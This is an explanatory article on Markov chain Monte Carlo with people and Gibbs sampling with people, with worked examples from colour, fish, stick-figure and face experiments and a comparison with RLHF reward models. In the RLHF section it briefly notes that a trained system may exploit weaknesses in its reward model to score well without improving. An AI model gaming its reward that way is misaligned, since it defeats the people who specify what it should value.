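# Iterated sampling with human participants as a way to elicit preferences and values

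## What does it mean to sample from a person's judgements?

Iterated sampling with human participants is a family of experimental methods from cognitive science. The researcher asks for many small judgements in sequence, and each answer determines what the next question shows. No single answer matters much, but if people choose in roughly the way the theory assumes, the answers together behave like random draws from a probability distribution. That distribution represents how strongly each possible colour, face or sound fits an idea, which the participants could never have written down themselves. In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, Sanborn and Griffiths had participants choose between two items at every step. Other versions give people a slider, or ask them to reproduce from memory what the previous person made.

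Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Gibbs Sampling with People*, wanted to find the colours that people associate with eight words, including "lavender". They described each colour by its hue (0 to 360, around the colour wheel), saturation (0 to 100) and lightness (0 to 100). Each chain of answers starts at a random colour, say a dark olive. The first participant sees that colour, the word "lavender", and a slider that changes only the hue, and moves the slider to the colour that best matches the word. The best match may be a murky dark purple, because saturation and lightness haven't changed. A second participant starts from that purple and adjusts the saturation, a third adjusts the lightness, and a fourth adjusts the hue again. Each chain ran for 30 answers, or ten rounds of the three sliders. There were five chains per word, and nobody answered twice in the same chain.

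The procedure produces a list of colours. Once the chain has run long enough that its arbitrary starting point no longer matters, colours that fit the word well should appear more often than doubtful ones, so the list shows a range of lavenders as well as the one that fits best.

### Why not simply ask?

People do not have access to their own judgements as distributions. Someone who can easily recognise lavender, for example, cannot say what share of their idea of lavender lies between hue 260 and hue 270. The researcher has to reconstruct the distribution from simpler answers, and the obvious way is to show items one at a time and ask for a rating of each.

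Ratings work when the set is small, but the colour space above holds about 3.7 million colours in whole-number steps. As a benchmark, Harrison and colleagues collected direct ratings of 4,000 random colours, with about four ratings each. That took nearly 17,000 answers and reached roughly one colour in 900. The forty slider chains for all eight words took 1,200 answers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the ratings covered the whole space evenly and the chains didn't need to. But it does show how much effort ratings spend on poor matches, since most random colours look nothing like lavender and each takes as much work to rate as a good match.

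Colour is also an easy case because it has only three dimensions. Dividing each dimension into ten steps gives a thousand items, but with nine dimensions it gives a billion. Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010), in *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo*, used stick-figure animals described by nine numbers, and found that the giraffes, horses, cats and dogs each occupied a small region of the space. Almost any set of figures chosen in advance would have missed these regions. A researcher can do better by choosing figures from where they expect the giraffes to be, but then the experiment depends on already knowing much of the answer.

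Hsu, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying category representations for complex stimuli using discrete Markov chain Monte Carlo*, point out that a rating question such as "How good an example is this of a happy face?" can be hard to answer, whereas "Which is the better example?" is better defined. However, comparing every pair of n items takes n(n − 1)/2 trials. The study used 1,271 photographs of faces, which make 807,085 pairs, and each participant answered 452 questions in about 25 minutes. At that rate, comparing every pair once for a single emotion would take nearly 1,800 sessions, and most of the comparisons would be between two faces that don't fit the emotion.

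Sampling uses a person's earlier answers to choose what to ask about next. This puts most of the questions where the good examples are, instead of covering every possibility.

### Weights and utilities

A person's *subjective distribution* is the set of relative weights that their judgements give to the possible items, based on how likely, typical or desirable each seems. The weights can be any non-negative numbers, and dividing each by their total lets us treat them as probabilities. Sanborn and colleagues list object categories, degrees of belief, memory traces and the utilities behind choices as examples. The mathematics is the same whether people are judging what is typical or what is good, so the wording of the question has to specify which is meant. Whether people follow that wording is an empirical question.

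A *utility* is a number for how well an item meets the criterion in the question. People's choices depend on utility but are noisy, so the same person may pick differently on another day. Harrison and colleagues model the value that a person acts on as a fixed part plus a random part. The random part covers slips of perception and thought and, where several people share a chain, differences between them. Under a standard assumption about the noise, an item's weight grows exponentially with its utility, so adding 1.1 to the utility roughly triples the weight.

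A single best item would be simpler than the whole distribution, but the distribution can show that a category has more than one typical form. Hsu and colleagues give the example of an upset voice, which may be exceptionally loud or exceptionally quiet. Averaging the examples gives an ordinary speaking voice, which doesn't sound upset. A set of samples would show both the loud and the quiet clusters.

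### A chain with two colours

A *Markov chain* is a sequence in which the next state depends only on the current one. The lavender chain is a Markov chain, at least in principle, because each participant sees only the current colour and not the earlier ones.

Take the smallest useful case, a chain that moves between a purple and a blue. When it is at purple, it moves to blue with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays put. When it is at blue, it moves to purple with probability 0.3. The chance of finding it at purple then depends on where it began, but less and less:

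| Steps taken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started at purple | 100% | 90% | 84% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| Started at blue | 0% | 30% | 48% | 59% | 69% | 75% |

Both rows end at 75%. The chain's *stationary distribution*, the proportion of time it spends in each state once its starting point no longer matters, is 75% purple and 25% blue. A chain always settles like this if it can get from any state to any other and doesn't move between them in a fixed cycle.

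It is easy to see why 75 and 25 hold steady. Imagine 1,000 copies of the chain, with 750 at purple and 250 at blue. On the next step a tenth of the 750 leave for blue, which is 75 copies. Three tenths of the 250 leave for purple, which is also 75. The traffic cancels. *Detailed balance* is the condition that this happens between every pair of states. If π(x) is the long-run share of state x, and P(x→y) is the probability of moving from x to y in one step, then

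π(x) × P(x→y) = π(y) × P(y→x).

If the flows between every pair of states cancel, a condition called detailed balance, then no state gains or loses probability and π is stationary. A distribution can also be stationary without detailed balance. For example, a chain that always cycles through three states in the same direction spends a third of its time in each, but the flows between them don't cancel. Detailed balance is popular because it is easy to check one pair at a time.

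In *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, or MCMC, one starts with the distribution one wants and designs moves that have it as their stationary distribution. ("Monte Carlo" means learning about a distribution from random draws.) Physicists devised the first such method in 1953, and the usual method still has two steps. The computer generates a *proposal*, which is a candidate for the next state, then either accepts it or keeps the current state. In the simplest version the proposals are symmetric, meaning the computer is as likely to propose y from x as x from y.

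Suppose purple should have three times the weight of blue. Barker's acceptance rule accepts a proposal with probability equal to its share of the combined weight, which is 3/4 for purple against blue and 1/4 for blue against purple. If the computer proposes the other colour on 40% of steps, the chain moves from blue to purple with probability 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.3, and from purple to blue with probability 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1, as in the chain above. The original Metropolis rule always accepts a proposal with a higher weight, and accepts one with a lower weight with probability equal to the ratio of its weight to the current colour's, here 1/3. It reaches the same 75/25 split somewhat faster.

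Both rules use only the ratio of two weights, so they don't require the total, which in the colour space would mean weighing all 3.7 million colours. This makes it possible to use human participants, because a person who cannot list the weights can still compare two colours, and under the right conditions that person's choice can stand in for the acceptance rule. (With a slider, the person picks from a whole line of colours at once.) In ordinary MCMC the computer can calculate the weights but cannot easily sample in proportion to them, whereas here nobody can calculate the weights, and people's choices are the only evidence of them.

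The guarantee concerns the long run, and real chains are finite. *A simple introduction to Markov Chain Monte–Carlo sampling* (Van Ravenzwaaij, Cassey and Brown, 2016) gives a computed example in which the target is a bell curve centred on a test score of 100. A chain that started at 250 needed about 80 steps to reach the right region, and one that started at 650 needed about 300. Those early steps reflect the starting point rather than the target, so the analyst discards them as "burn-in". Proposals that are too small make the chain move slowly, while ones that are too large mostly land in improbable regions and get rejected. Neighbouring samples also resemble each other, so a thousand draws from a chain carry less information than a thousand independent ones.

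A computer can run another ten thousand steps overnight, but with people every step takes somebody's time, and thirty steps is not many. When Harrison and colleagues ran chains of that length with two-way choices instead of sliders, the averaged result for lavender was still the wrong colour.

### What AI developers do with comparisons

Developers of language models also collect choices between two items. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use an example in which a user asks who the South African president is, one model answers Jacob Zuma, another answers Cyril Ramaphosa with a note that this may have changed, and the user prefers the second. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on the subject, reports that almost everyone trains on such pairs and keeps ratings on the side; people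 can tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use the *Bradley–Terry model*, under which the probability of choosing item i over item j is

P(i over j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ) = e^rᵢ / (e^rᵢ + e^rⱼ),

where w is an item's weight and r, its score, is the logarithm of the weight. An item with three times the weight of its rival, or a score 1.1 higher, wins 75% of the time. Only differences between scores count, since adding ten to every score changes no prediction. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the formula to Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Bradley and Terry found it again in 1952, and psychologists know it from Luce's work of 1959.

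A *reward model* extends the scores to responses that nobody has compared. Developers usually take a trained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the model so that these numbers make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Bradley–Terry objective is still the most common one for this step. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, then trains the AI system to produce responses that score highly. The training also subtracts a penalty for differing from a reference model, typically the system before this stage. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the system may exploit weaknesses in the reward model and score well without improving.

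*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) describes the purpose of a reward model as encoding "human values", and the quotation marks are fair. Lambert objects that one number has to capture helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the design of the interface. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, raise the formal objection that no assignment of single scores can represent preferences that run in a circle, where most people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. They instead use the comparisons directly to define the moves of a Markov chain over a model's outputs. A computer runs that chain using a learned model of the comparisons, whereas people make the moves in the cognitive experiments.

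Barker's acceptance rule and the Bradley–Terry model are the same formula, so a psychologist running a chain and a developer fitting a reward model may ask a person the same question and make the same assumption about the answer. But the psychologist keeps the items that the chain visited, while the developer keeps a function that can score any item. Could the samples replace fitted scores for at least part of the job of specifying what an AI system should value?

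One test of the method is how many human judgements it needs to produce something usable, compared with using the same judgements to train a reward model. Another is bias, since the samples may reflect the question's wording, the choice of participants or the order of trials as much as anyone's values. Most of the evidence so far concerns colours, faces, sounds and animal shapes. A chain for the word "lavender" records what people match to the word, which differs from what they like and differs even more from what they think is right. The last test is scale, because three numbers can describe a colour, while a page of medical advice has no obvious short list of features to adjust.

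## How can choices between two options become samples?

Sanborn and Griffiths introduced *Markov chain Monte Carlo with people* (MCMCP) in 2007. In this method, a human participant performs the accept-or-reject step of an MCMC algorithm. The computer generates the proposals and keeps the records, and the participant only picks one of two items.

### One step of the chain

Say a researcher wants to study someone's idea of a giraffe, and has a program that draws four-legged stick figures from a list of numbers such as neck length and head angle. The chain starts at an arbitrary figure, which is the current item. The program makes a proposal by slightly changing that figure's numbers at random. It then shows the participant both figures and asks which one is the giraffe, placing them randomly so that the participant can't tell which is the current item. The figure the participant picks becomes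 or remains the current item, and the program adds it to the list of samples, even if it is already there. The next proposal is a random variation on the current item.

The repeats are informative because a figure that beats ten proposals in a row fills ten more places in the list, while one that loses immediately gets only one place.

Proposals have to be symmetric, as in ordinary MCMC. Drawing each proposal from a bell curve centred on the current item achieves this, except near the edge of the range. A colour with the maximum lightness of 100 has no lighter neighbours, so about half of the proposals from there fall outside the range. Sanborn and colleagues counted every out-of-range proposal as a rejection, without showing it to the participant, and added another copy of the current item to the list. If the program redrew those proposals until they landed inside the range, it would propose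 each darker neighbour from the edge twice as often as it proposed the edge from that neighbour, and the samples would contain only about half as many edge colours as they should.

With symmetric proposals, the chain has π as its stationary distribution if the participant accepts a proposal x* over the current item x with the probability given by Barker's rule:

A(x*; x) = π(x*) / (π(x*) + π(x)).

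The flow from x to x* is π(x) times the probability q of proposing x* times the probability of accepting it, which gives q × π(x) × π(x*) / (π(x*) + π(x)). Swapping x and x* leaves this expression unchanged, so the flow back is the same size and detailed balance holds.

The mathematics guarantees the right samples if people choose by this rule, but it is no evidence that they do. Psychologists had long used the same formula, called the Luce choice rule, because it fits many choices between two options well. Two theoretical arguments also support the rule, based on different assumptions about how participants decide.

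### The choice as a guess about category membership

Sanborn and Griffiths start with a small inference problem. A participant sees two objects, x₁ and x₂, and learns that one of them comes from a category c, such as giraffes. The other comes from somewhere else. Let p(x|c) be the probability that the category produces object x, and g(x) the probability that the other source produces it. If the participant has no reason beforehand to favour either object, Bayes' rule gives

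P(x₁ is the member) = p(x₁|c) g(x₂) / [p(x₁|c) g(x₂) + p(x₂|c) g(x₁)].

When g is the same for both objects it cancels, which leaves

P(x₁ is the member) = p(x₁|c) / [p(x₁|c) + p(x₂|c)].

This is Barker's rule with the category distribution as its target. The equal starting odds are easy to accept because the program places the objects at random. A constant g is a stronger assumption, but it only has to hold locally. If g changes slowly and the proposal is a small variation on the current item, g will have similar values for both.

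When g is not constant, the chain samples from p(x|c)/g(x) instead of p(x|c), as you can see by dividing the top and bottom of the longer formula by g(x₁)g(x₂). For example, a participant who assumes that the other animal is a horse would favour necks that no horse could have, so the samples would contain more exaggerated giraffes than the participant's own idea of the category does.

The chain also requires the participant to choose each option with the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to it. For example, a participant might be asked which of two fish, 4.7 cm or 4.4 cm tall, came from a fish farm whose fish have an average height of 4.72 cm and a standard deviation of 0.31 cm. The taller one has a 63% chance of being the farm fish. Under *probability matching*, the participant picks it 63% of the time and is right about 53% of the time. A participant who always picked it would be right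 63% of the time, but a chain of such choices would move to the nearest peak of the distribution and stay there.

People match probabilities in many experiments. Harrison and colleagues object that a convincing model should explain why people would use this inferior strategy. They also point out that the derivation makes sense only for categories. A participant choosing the more pleasant of two chords isn't guessing which one came from a class of pleasant chords.

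### The choice as a noisy comparison

The other derivation puts the randomness in the participant's evaluation of the items, so that the decision itself can be as sensible as one likes. Each item has a fixed utility ℓ plus a random error n, and the participant picks the item with the higher total. They choose item 1 whenever

ℓ₁ + n₁ > ℓ₂ + n₂, or equivalently n₂ − n₁ < ℓ₁ − ℓ₂.

The result depends on how the errors vary. The usual assumption is that they are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve. The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution, which gives

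P(choose 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂))).

Here γ is the *inverse temperature*, which measures how consistently people pick the better option. It is the reciprocal of the scale of the errors, so small errors mean a large γ. If an item's utility is the logarithm of its subjective probability, so that ℓ = log p, the formula becomes

P(choose 1) = p₁^γ / (p₁^γ + p₂^γ).

At γ = 1 this is Barker's rule again, now with a participant who always picks whichever item seems better at that moment.

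Sanborn and colleagues mentioned this argument in 2010 as one of several justifications, applying it to people whose estimates of log probability are noisy. Ten years later, Harrison and colleagues made it the foundation of the method and let ℓ be the utility of an item under any criterion. Without this step, there would be little reason to apply MCMCP to preferences. With ℓ defined this way, the chain samples items in proportion to e^(γℓ), whether the question is about lavender, pleasantness or, in principle, what an assistant ought to do.

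The derivation still relies on a convenient choice of noise distribution. Normally distributed errors give a very similar S-shaped relation between utility and choice probability, but the match with Barker's rule is then only approximate. The errors must also be independent and have the same scale for every item, and real choices can violate these conditions.

### How consistency changes the samples

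Suppose a person's subjective distribution for "lavender" covers only three colours, with weights of 0.6 for purple, 0.3 for blue and 0.1 for grey. At each step the program proposes one of the two other colours, each with probability ½. At γ = 1 the person accepts blue over purple with probability 0.3/0.9 = ⅓, and purple over blue with probability ⅔. The flows between every pair of colours cancel:

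| Pair | Flow from the first to the second | Flow back |
|---|---|---|
| Purple and blue | 0.6 × ½ × ⅓ = 0.100 | 0.3 × ½ × ⅔ = 0.100 |
| Purple and grey | 0.6 × ½ × 1/7 = 0.043 | 0.1 × ½ × 6/7 = 0.043 |
| Blue and grey | 0.3 × ½ × ¼ = 0.0375 | 0.1 × ½ × ¾ = 0.0375 |

So the chain spends 60%, 30% and 10% of its time at the three colours, as it should.

Now let the same person choose more consistently, with γ = 2. The choice rule squares each weight, so purple beats blue with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.09) = 0.8. The chain's stationary distribution is proportional to the squared weights 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing these by their total of 0.46 gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. In general, a chain whose target at γ = 1 is p has a target proportional to p^γ:

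| γ | Purple chosen over blue | Share of purple | Share of blue | Share of grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.97 | 0.03 | under 0.001 |

The order of the colours never changes, but their shares change a great deal. The researcher cannot work out from the choices alone which row applies. A person with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a γ of 2 chooses exactly like a person with weights of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 and a γ of 1. As Sanborn and colleagues acknowledge, the method recovers a distribution only up to an unknown exponent. The peaks are in the right places, but their widths depend on γ. For a bell curve, the standard deviation is divided by the square root of γ, so a γ of 4 halves it.

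This is a problem when measuring uncertainty. In *A Bayesian cognition approach for belief updating of correlation judgement* (2020), researchers measured what people believed about the correlation between pairs of variables. Participants chose which of two lines was more likely to represent the true relationship, 100 times for each pair. The researchers took the average of each chain as the person's prior belief and the range containing the middle 95% of the samples as the uncertainty around it. The average isn't affected much, but very consistent choosers would seem more certain than they are, because the range narrows as γ grows.

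The same problem would affect anyone trying to measure how much weight people give to different values. If grey in the table were a minority's view of how an AI system should behave, its share could be 10% or 2% depending on how consistently people answered. A chain can show that the view exists and ranks third, but not how much support it has without an independent estimate of γ.

### Fish with a known distribution

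To test the method, a researcher needs to already know a distribution that people hold. Sanborn and Griffiths created one by training participants to tell apart two kinds of schematic fish, all 9.1 cm long but of different heights. Ocean fish were equally likely to have any height between 2.63 and 5.76 cm. The heights of farm fish followed a bell curve with an average of either 3.66 or 4.72 cm and a standard deviation of either 0.31 or 0.13 cm, which made four groups of participants. In each training trial, a participant saw one fish, said where it came from, and learned whether that was right.

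After 120 training trials, participants alternated between blocks of 60 chain trials and blocks of 60 training trials. In a chain trial, they saw two fish and picked the one they thought came from the farm. One fish was the current item of a chain and the other was the proposal, so neither was drawn from the farm distribution. Each participant worked on three chains at once, starting from a short fish, a medium one and a tall one, and made 80 choices in each.

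Sanborn and colleagues mixed in the extra training to help keep each participant's idea of a farm fish from changing during the task, since a chain can only sample from a distribution that stays fixed while the person answers. In a pilot study with all the training at the start, one participant's three chains came together and then moved up and down as a group. That could be chance, but it is also what one would expect if the fish on the screen were changing the person's idea of a farm fish.

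The researchers recruited 50 people and excluded ten. One didn't finish, one had a chain that ran to the edge of the range, and eight had chains that never crossed. Chains that start far apart should cross at some point if they have all settled into the same distribution. For most of the remaining 40 people, this took about 20 trials, so the researchers discarded the first 20 of the 80 trials in each chain and pooled the other 60.

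People who had learned about taller farm fish produced taller samples, and the sample averages were close to the true ones. Samples from people trained on the wider distributions also varied more, but this result was weak considering that one training distribution was more than twice as wide as the other. The difference only just reached significance on a one-sided test (t = 2.01 with 38 degrees of freedom) and would have narrowly missed it on a two-sided one. The samples also tended to vary more than the fish that people had trained on.

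Sanborn and Griffiths suggest that participants either couldn't see the heights precisely or had a γ below 1. The fuller 2010 paper favours the first explanation. It adds an experiment in which everyone learned a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.39 cm, wider than any of the four above, and the spread of the samples did not differ significantly from that of the distribution. Imprecise perception would affect narrow categories most, and the narrowest had a standard deviation of 1.3 mm, the smallest height difference the screen could show.

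That extra experiment also varied the question. Some participants chose the fish that "came from the fish farm", some chose the better example of a farm fish, and others chose the fish more likely to have come from the farm. Sanborn and colleagues argue that all three questions should lead to Barker's rule. The average and spread did not differ significantly from the trained values for any of the questions, but each analysis included only ten to twelve people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

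Excluding the people whose chains didn't cross makes the method look a little better than it is. They were eight of the 50 participants, and the chains had most obviously failed for them after 240 choices. Crossing is also a lenient test, since chains can cross before they have settled, as Sanborn and Griffiths point out. Still, the exclusions depended only on whether the chains met, not on whether they met in the right place, so they could not by themselves have produced the accurate averages.

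### Animals without a known distribution

The 2007 paper also tests the method on categories people already knew, the shapes of giraffes, horses, cats and dogs, but it shows the results of only one participant. That person's chains started from the same three figures for every animal, then moved to a different part of the nine-dimensional space for each one. The average figure for each animal looked like that animal.

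In 2010, Sanborn and colleagues reported the experiment with eight participants. Each participant did one session per animal, and each session had 999 choices split between three chains, for nearly 32,000 choices in total. The figures rotated slowly so that no single viewpoint would affect the choice. After pilot tests, the researchers set the typical size of a change to 7% of each dimension's range, aiming for people to accept 20 to 40% of the proposals. The actual rates ranged from 14 to 31%.

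After discarding the first 250 trials of each chain, the researchers again found average figures that mostly resembled the right animals. The samples also showed that neck length and neck angle distinguished the giraffes, and that the cats had the longest tails and the shortest heads. One person's giraffes filled, on average, only about 0.004% of the available space.

In a fifth session, the same people did a more conventional task, sorting 1,000 random figures one at a time into the four categories. The researchers then averaged the figures in each category and asked 80 new people to compare these averages with the ones from the chains. The averages from the chains got 99% of the votes for giraffes, 73% for horses and 69% for dogs, but only 25% for cats.

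The comparison was uneven because the sorting task used a much smaller range of figures, taken from an earlier study. Only 0.4% of the chain samples fell inside that range, so the sorted averages were bound to miss most of what people considered typical. But a researcher who had used only the sorting task would have had little chance of noticing that the range was too small.

Sorting also has a limitation that no choice of range would remove. Suppose two categories are bell curves of equal width along one dimension, with averages at −1 and 1 and a variance of 1. For an item at position x, the log odds of belonging to the upper category are 2x. If the averages move to −3 and 3 and the variance rises to 3, the log odds are still 2x. People would therefore sort every item exactly as before, although the typical members are now three times as far from the boundary. Sorting gives information about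 the boundary between categories but not about their centres. Choosing the better of two examples does give information about the centre.

The chains were much less useful for predicting how people would sort. Sanborn and colleagues used the samples to predict each participant's answers in the fifth session and were right 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Few of the samples came from the region that the sorting task covered, which may explain part of the failure. Even so, a good estimate of the typical giraffe did little to help them predict how people classify unusual animals. If the items were an AI system's actions instead of stick figures, the unusual cases would often matter most.

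### Red apples and green apples

Sanborn and colleagues used apples, grapes and oranges to test whether the chains could find more than one typical form of a category. Three numbers set the shape of each fruit and three set its colour. Apples might well have two typical forms, red and green, with poor examples in between, and a chain that takes small steps could stay near one for a very long time without reaching the other. The researchers therefore had 10% of proposals jump to a random colour and another 10% jump to a random shape.

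This didn't solve the problem. Eight people each made about 2,000 choices per fruit, but they accepted only 2.5 to 15% of the proposals, and the chains did not mix well. The samples formed separate clusters, but simulations showed that three chains that hadn't yet settled could produce similar clusters even if the category had only one peak. The researchers could not tell whether the clusters reflected two kinds of apple or three unfinished chains, so they treated the experiment as a demonstration.

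A large γ makes this worse, because consistent choosers almost never accept the poor examples between two peaks. Computer scientists deal with this problem by running extra chains with a lower γ, which cross the gaps more easily, and occasionally swapping items between chains. Sanborn and colleagues suggest that researchers might do this with people by changing the instructions or the rewards so that participants choose more or less carefully, but they did not try it.

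### A comparison with reverse correlation

Psychologists already had a way to picture what people have in mind, called *reverse correlation*. In a typical version, the researcher adds random visual noise to a face, and participants judge which of several hundred resulting images fit a category such as "happy". Averaging the images they pick gives an estimate of how they imagine a happy face. The noise is random on every trial, so participants' earlier answers don't affect what they see next.

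*Testing the Efficiency of Markov Chain Monte Carlo With People* (Martin, Griffiths and Sanborn, 2012) compared MCMCP with reverse correlation on happy and sad faces. It used faces made from *eigenfaces*, patterns of variation computed from a set of photographs. Mixing these patterns in different proportions produces new, fairly realistic faces, and the chain moves by changing the proportions. MCMCP gave better estimates of both categories in fewer trials. According to Hsu and colleagues, who later worked with the same photographs, success was measured by how soon the average face came to represent the emotion, and the average of the faces in the chains did so before the average from reverse correlation.

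One would expect this from a method that uses each answer to choose the next question, and it is useful evidence that the adaptive part works with real participants. Later versions of reverse correlation need fewer trials, for instance because they show many noisy faces at once, so the advantage may be smaller today than it was in 2012. The faces that the computer can generate also limit the result. When Hsu and colleagues had 40 people rate average faces from very sad to very happy, those from happy chains of real photographs scored higher than those from the eigenface chains.

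Average faces, like average giraffes, can show whether the samples have the right centre, but not whether they contain different kinds of happy face in the right proportions, which γ distorts. So far only the fish experiments have checked the spread of the samples against a known answer, in one dimension and with mixed results. Sliders are a strong alternative to two-way choices even for finding good examples, since Harrison and colleagues got clearly better colours from them.

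## What changes when people move a slider?

In *Gibbs sampling with people* (GSP), the slider method from the lavender example, each participant adjusts one dimension of an item and the next participant adjusts another. Harrison and colleagues named it after Gibbs sampling, a standard way for a computer to draw samples from a distribution over items with several dimensions.

### One dimension at a time

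In ordinary Gibbs sampling, the computer changes one dimension of the current item and holds the others fixed. It picks the new value at random, with each value's probability proportional to the weight of the resulting item. Then it does the same for the next dimension, and so on in rotation.

Suppose lavender could be only four colours, and a person's weights for them are 6 for light purple, 2 for dark purple, 1 for light blue and 1 for dark blue. If the current colour is dark blue and the slider changes the hue, the options are dark purple and dark blue, with weights of 2 and 1. The person should therefore pick dark purple two thirds of the time. If the next slider changes the lightness of that dark purple, the person should pick light purple with probability 6/8. The table shows where a chain that starts at dark blue is likely to be after each step:

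| | Light purple | Dark purple | Light blue | Dark blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| After the hue slider | 0% | 66.7% | 0% | 33.3% |
| After the lightness slider | 50.0% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| After the hue slider again | 57.1% | 22.2% | 9.5% | 11.1% |
| After the lightness slider again | 59.5% | 19.8% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Long run | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

After two rounds the chain has nearly reached its long-run shares, which match the weights. Once it reaches them, further slider moves don't change the shares. Of 1,000 copies of the chain at that point, 600 would be at light purple and 100 at light blue. Moving the hue slider leaves 6/7 of these 700 at light purple and 1/7 at light blue, so the numbers are still 600 and 100. The numbers for the 300 dark copies also stay the same, and so do all the numbers when the lightness slider moves.

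Whatever the participant chooses with the slider becomes the next item, so there are no proposals to reject. In the stick-figure experiments, by contrast, people rejected at least two thirds of the proposals, which left the animal unchanged on most trials.

### From slider positions to samples

The example assumes that people set a slider at random in proportion to the weights, although they are told to find the best position. Harrison and colleagues resolve this mismatch with the same noisy utilities they use for two-way choices. They divide the slider into positions and give position i a fixed utility ℓᵢ plus a random error. The participant picks the position with the highest total.

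To find how often position i wins, first suppose its error has some particular value ε. It then beats position j if j's error is smaller than ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ + ε. If the errors are independent, the probability of beating all the other positions is the product of the probabilities of beating each one. Averaging this product over every possible ε gives the answer. For errors that follow a Gumbel distribution, it simplifies to

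P(choose i) = e^(γℓᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(γℓⱼ),

where the sum covers all the positions on the slider. This formula is known as the *softmax*. With only two positions it becomes the choice rule from the previous section. If three positions have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, a person with γ = 1 picks them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. At γ = 2 the figures are about 2%, 12% and 87%.

If we give every item z in the whole space the weight e^(γℓ(z)), the softmax picks among the items along one slider in proportion to their weights, which is the random draw that Gibbs sampling requires. A chain of slider settings therefore samples items in proportion to e^(γℓ(z)), the same target as a chain of two-way choices, so using a slider still leaves γ unknown.

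Some of the assumptions are harder to accept for a slider than for two separate items. Neighbouring positions look almost alike, so someone who overrates one purple will probably overrate the next one too, and the errors won't be independent. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a later model could include the correlation. Differences between people cause a similar problem, since a person whose idea of lavender is bluer than average will favour a whole stretch of the hue slider.

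The formula also assumes that the participant considers every position, which few people do. Harrison and colleagues expect this to matter little, because people concentrate on the promising part of the slider and can guess what lies between the positions they try. As with two-way choices, the e^(γℓ) result is an approximation, and only experiments can show how accurate it is.

### What a slider gains and what it needs

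A choice between two options gives at most one *bit* of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question. A hue slider with 360 positions could give up to about 8.5 bits. People don't set a hue to the exact degree, so the real figure is lower, but an answer that narrows the hue to an eighth of the colour wheel still gives three bits.

With sliders, the researcher also doesn't have to choose how far proposals should be from the current item. With two-way choices, finding the right distance takes pilot tests, and it depends on the number of dimensions. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) gives the standard result for a chain whose proposals change every dimension at once. To keep a reasonable share of acceptances, the steps must shrink with the square root of the number of dimensions, and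 the time the chain takes to settle grows in proportion to that number. Sliders also take longer with more dimensions, since one round of ten dimensions takes ten answers, but each answer can move the item across the full range of a dimension.

Finally, people may find it easier to judge items that differ in only one respect. Harrison and colleagues consider this plausible but did not test it separately. Their method introduced both the slider and the single dimension, so either could be responsible for an improvement. A method can vary one dimension at a time without a slider. In an earlier study of what people consider random, participants filled in missing coin flips, which also amounts to a Gibbs sampler, but each answer was only heads or tails. Cherep and colleagues also change one dimension at a time and use two-way choices, but AI models make those choices, so their results provide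 little evidence about whether the slider or the single dimension helps people.

In exchange, the researcher has to describe the items with a few dimensions that each make a visible or audible difference. A participant can't move an item in a direction that the researcher left out. The directions also affect how easily a chain gets from one good region to another. Suppose light purple and dark green both have a weight of 10, while dark purple and light green have a weight of 1. If each slider changes only hue or only lightness, the chain must pass through a poor colour to get between the two good ones. At γ = 1, a participant picks the poor colour with probability 1/11, and at γ = 3 this falls to about one in a thousand. With a slider that ran straight from light purple to dark green, the participant would pick the other good colour half the time.

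### Averaging several answers

Each step of a slider chain can also use several people. In *aggregation*, several participants set the same slider from the same starting item, and the program passes on their average or the most popular region of the slider. To find that region, it smooths the answers into a curve and takes the peak. (For hue, a plain average fails because 350 and 10 are both red but average to 180, a bluish green. Harrison and colleagues used a circular average, which gives 0.)

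"Gibbs Sampling with People" presents aggregation as a way to reduce noise, and averaging does make the chain behave as if people were more consistent. If one person's settings follow a bell curve, the average of ten settings has the same centre but a standard deviation smaller by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Multiplying γ by ten has the same effect, so for a distribution that is a bell curve in every dimension, a chain that passes on the average of ten answers samples from p^(10γ) instead of p^γ. With enough answers per step, the chain hardly samples at all. It moves to the best value on each dimension in turn, a method called coordinate descent, and stops when no single slider can improve the item.

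That is useful for finding a good example. Harrison and colleagues say they usually want the noise to be small, although some noise helps the chain explore. Several people can also use the same set of images or sounds, which saves time when the computer is slow to make them.

Aggregation is much less useful for finding out how opinion is spread. Suppose 70% of people put a slider near one end and 30% put it near the other. The average of ten answers will usually fall in between, where nobody wants it. Passing the more popular end to the next step avoids this compromise but mostly removes the minority's view. With ten answers per step and ties broken at random, the minority's end is chosen about 10% of the time, and more answers would push this towards zero. A chain without aggregation would pass on that end 30% of the time.

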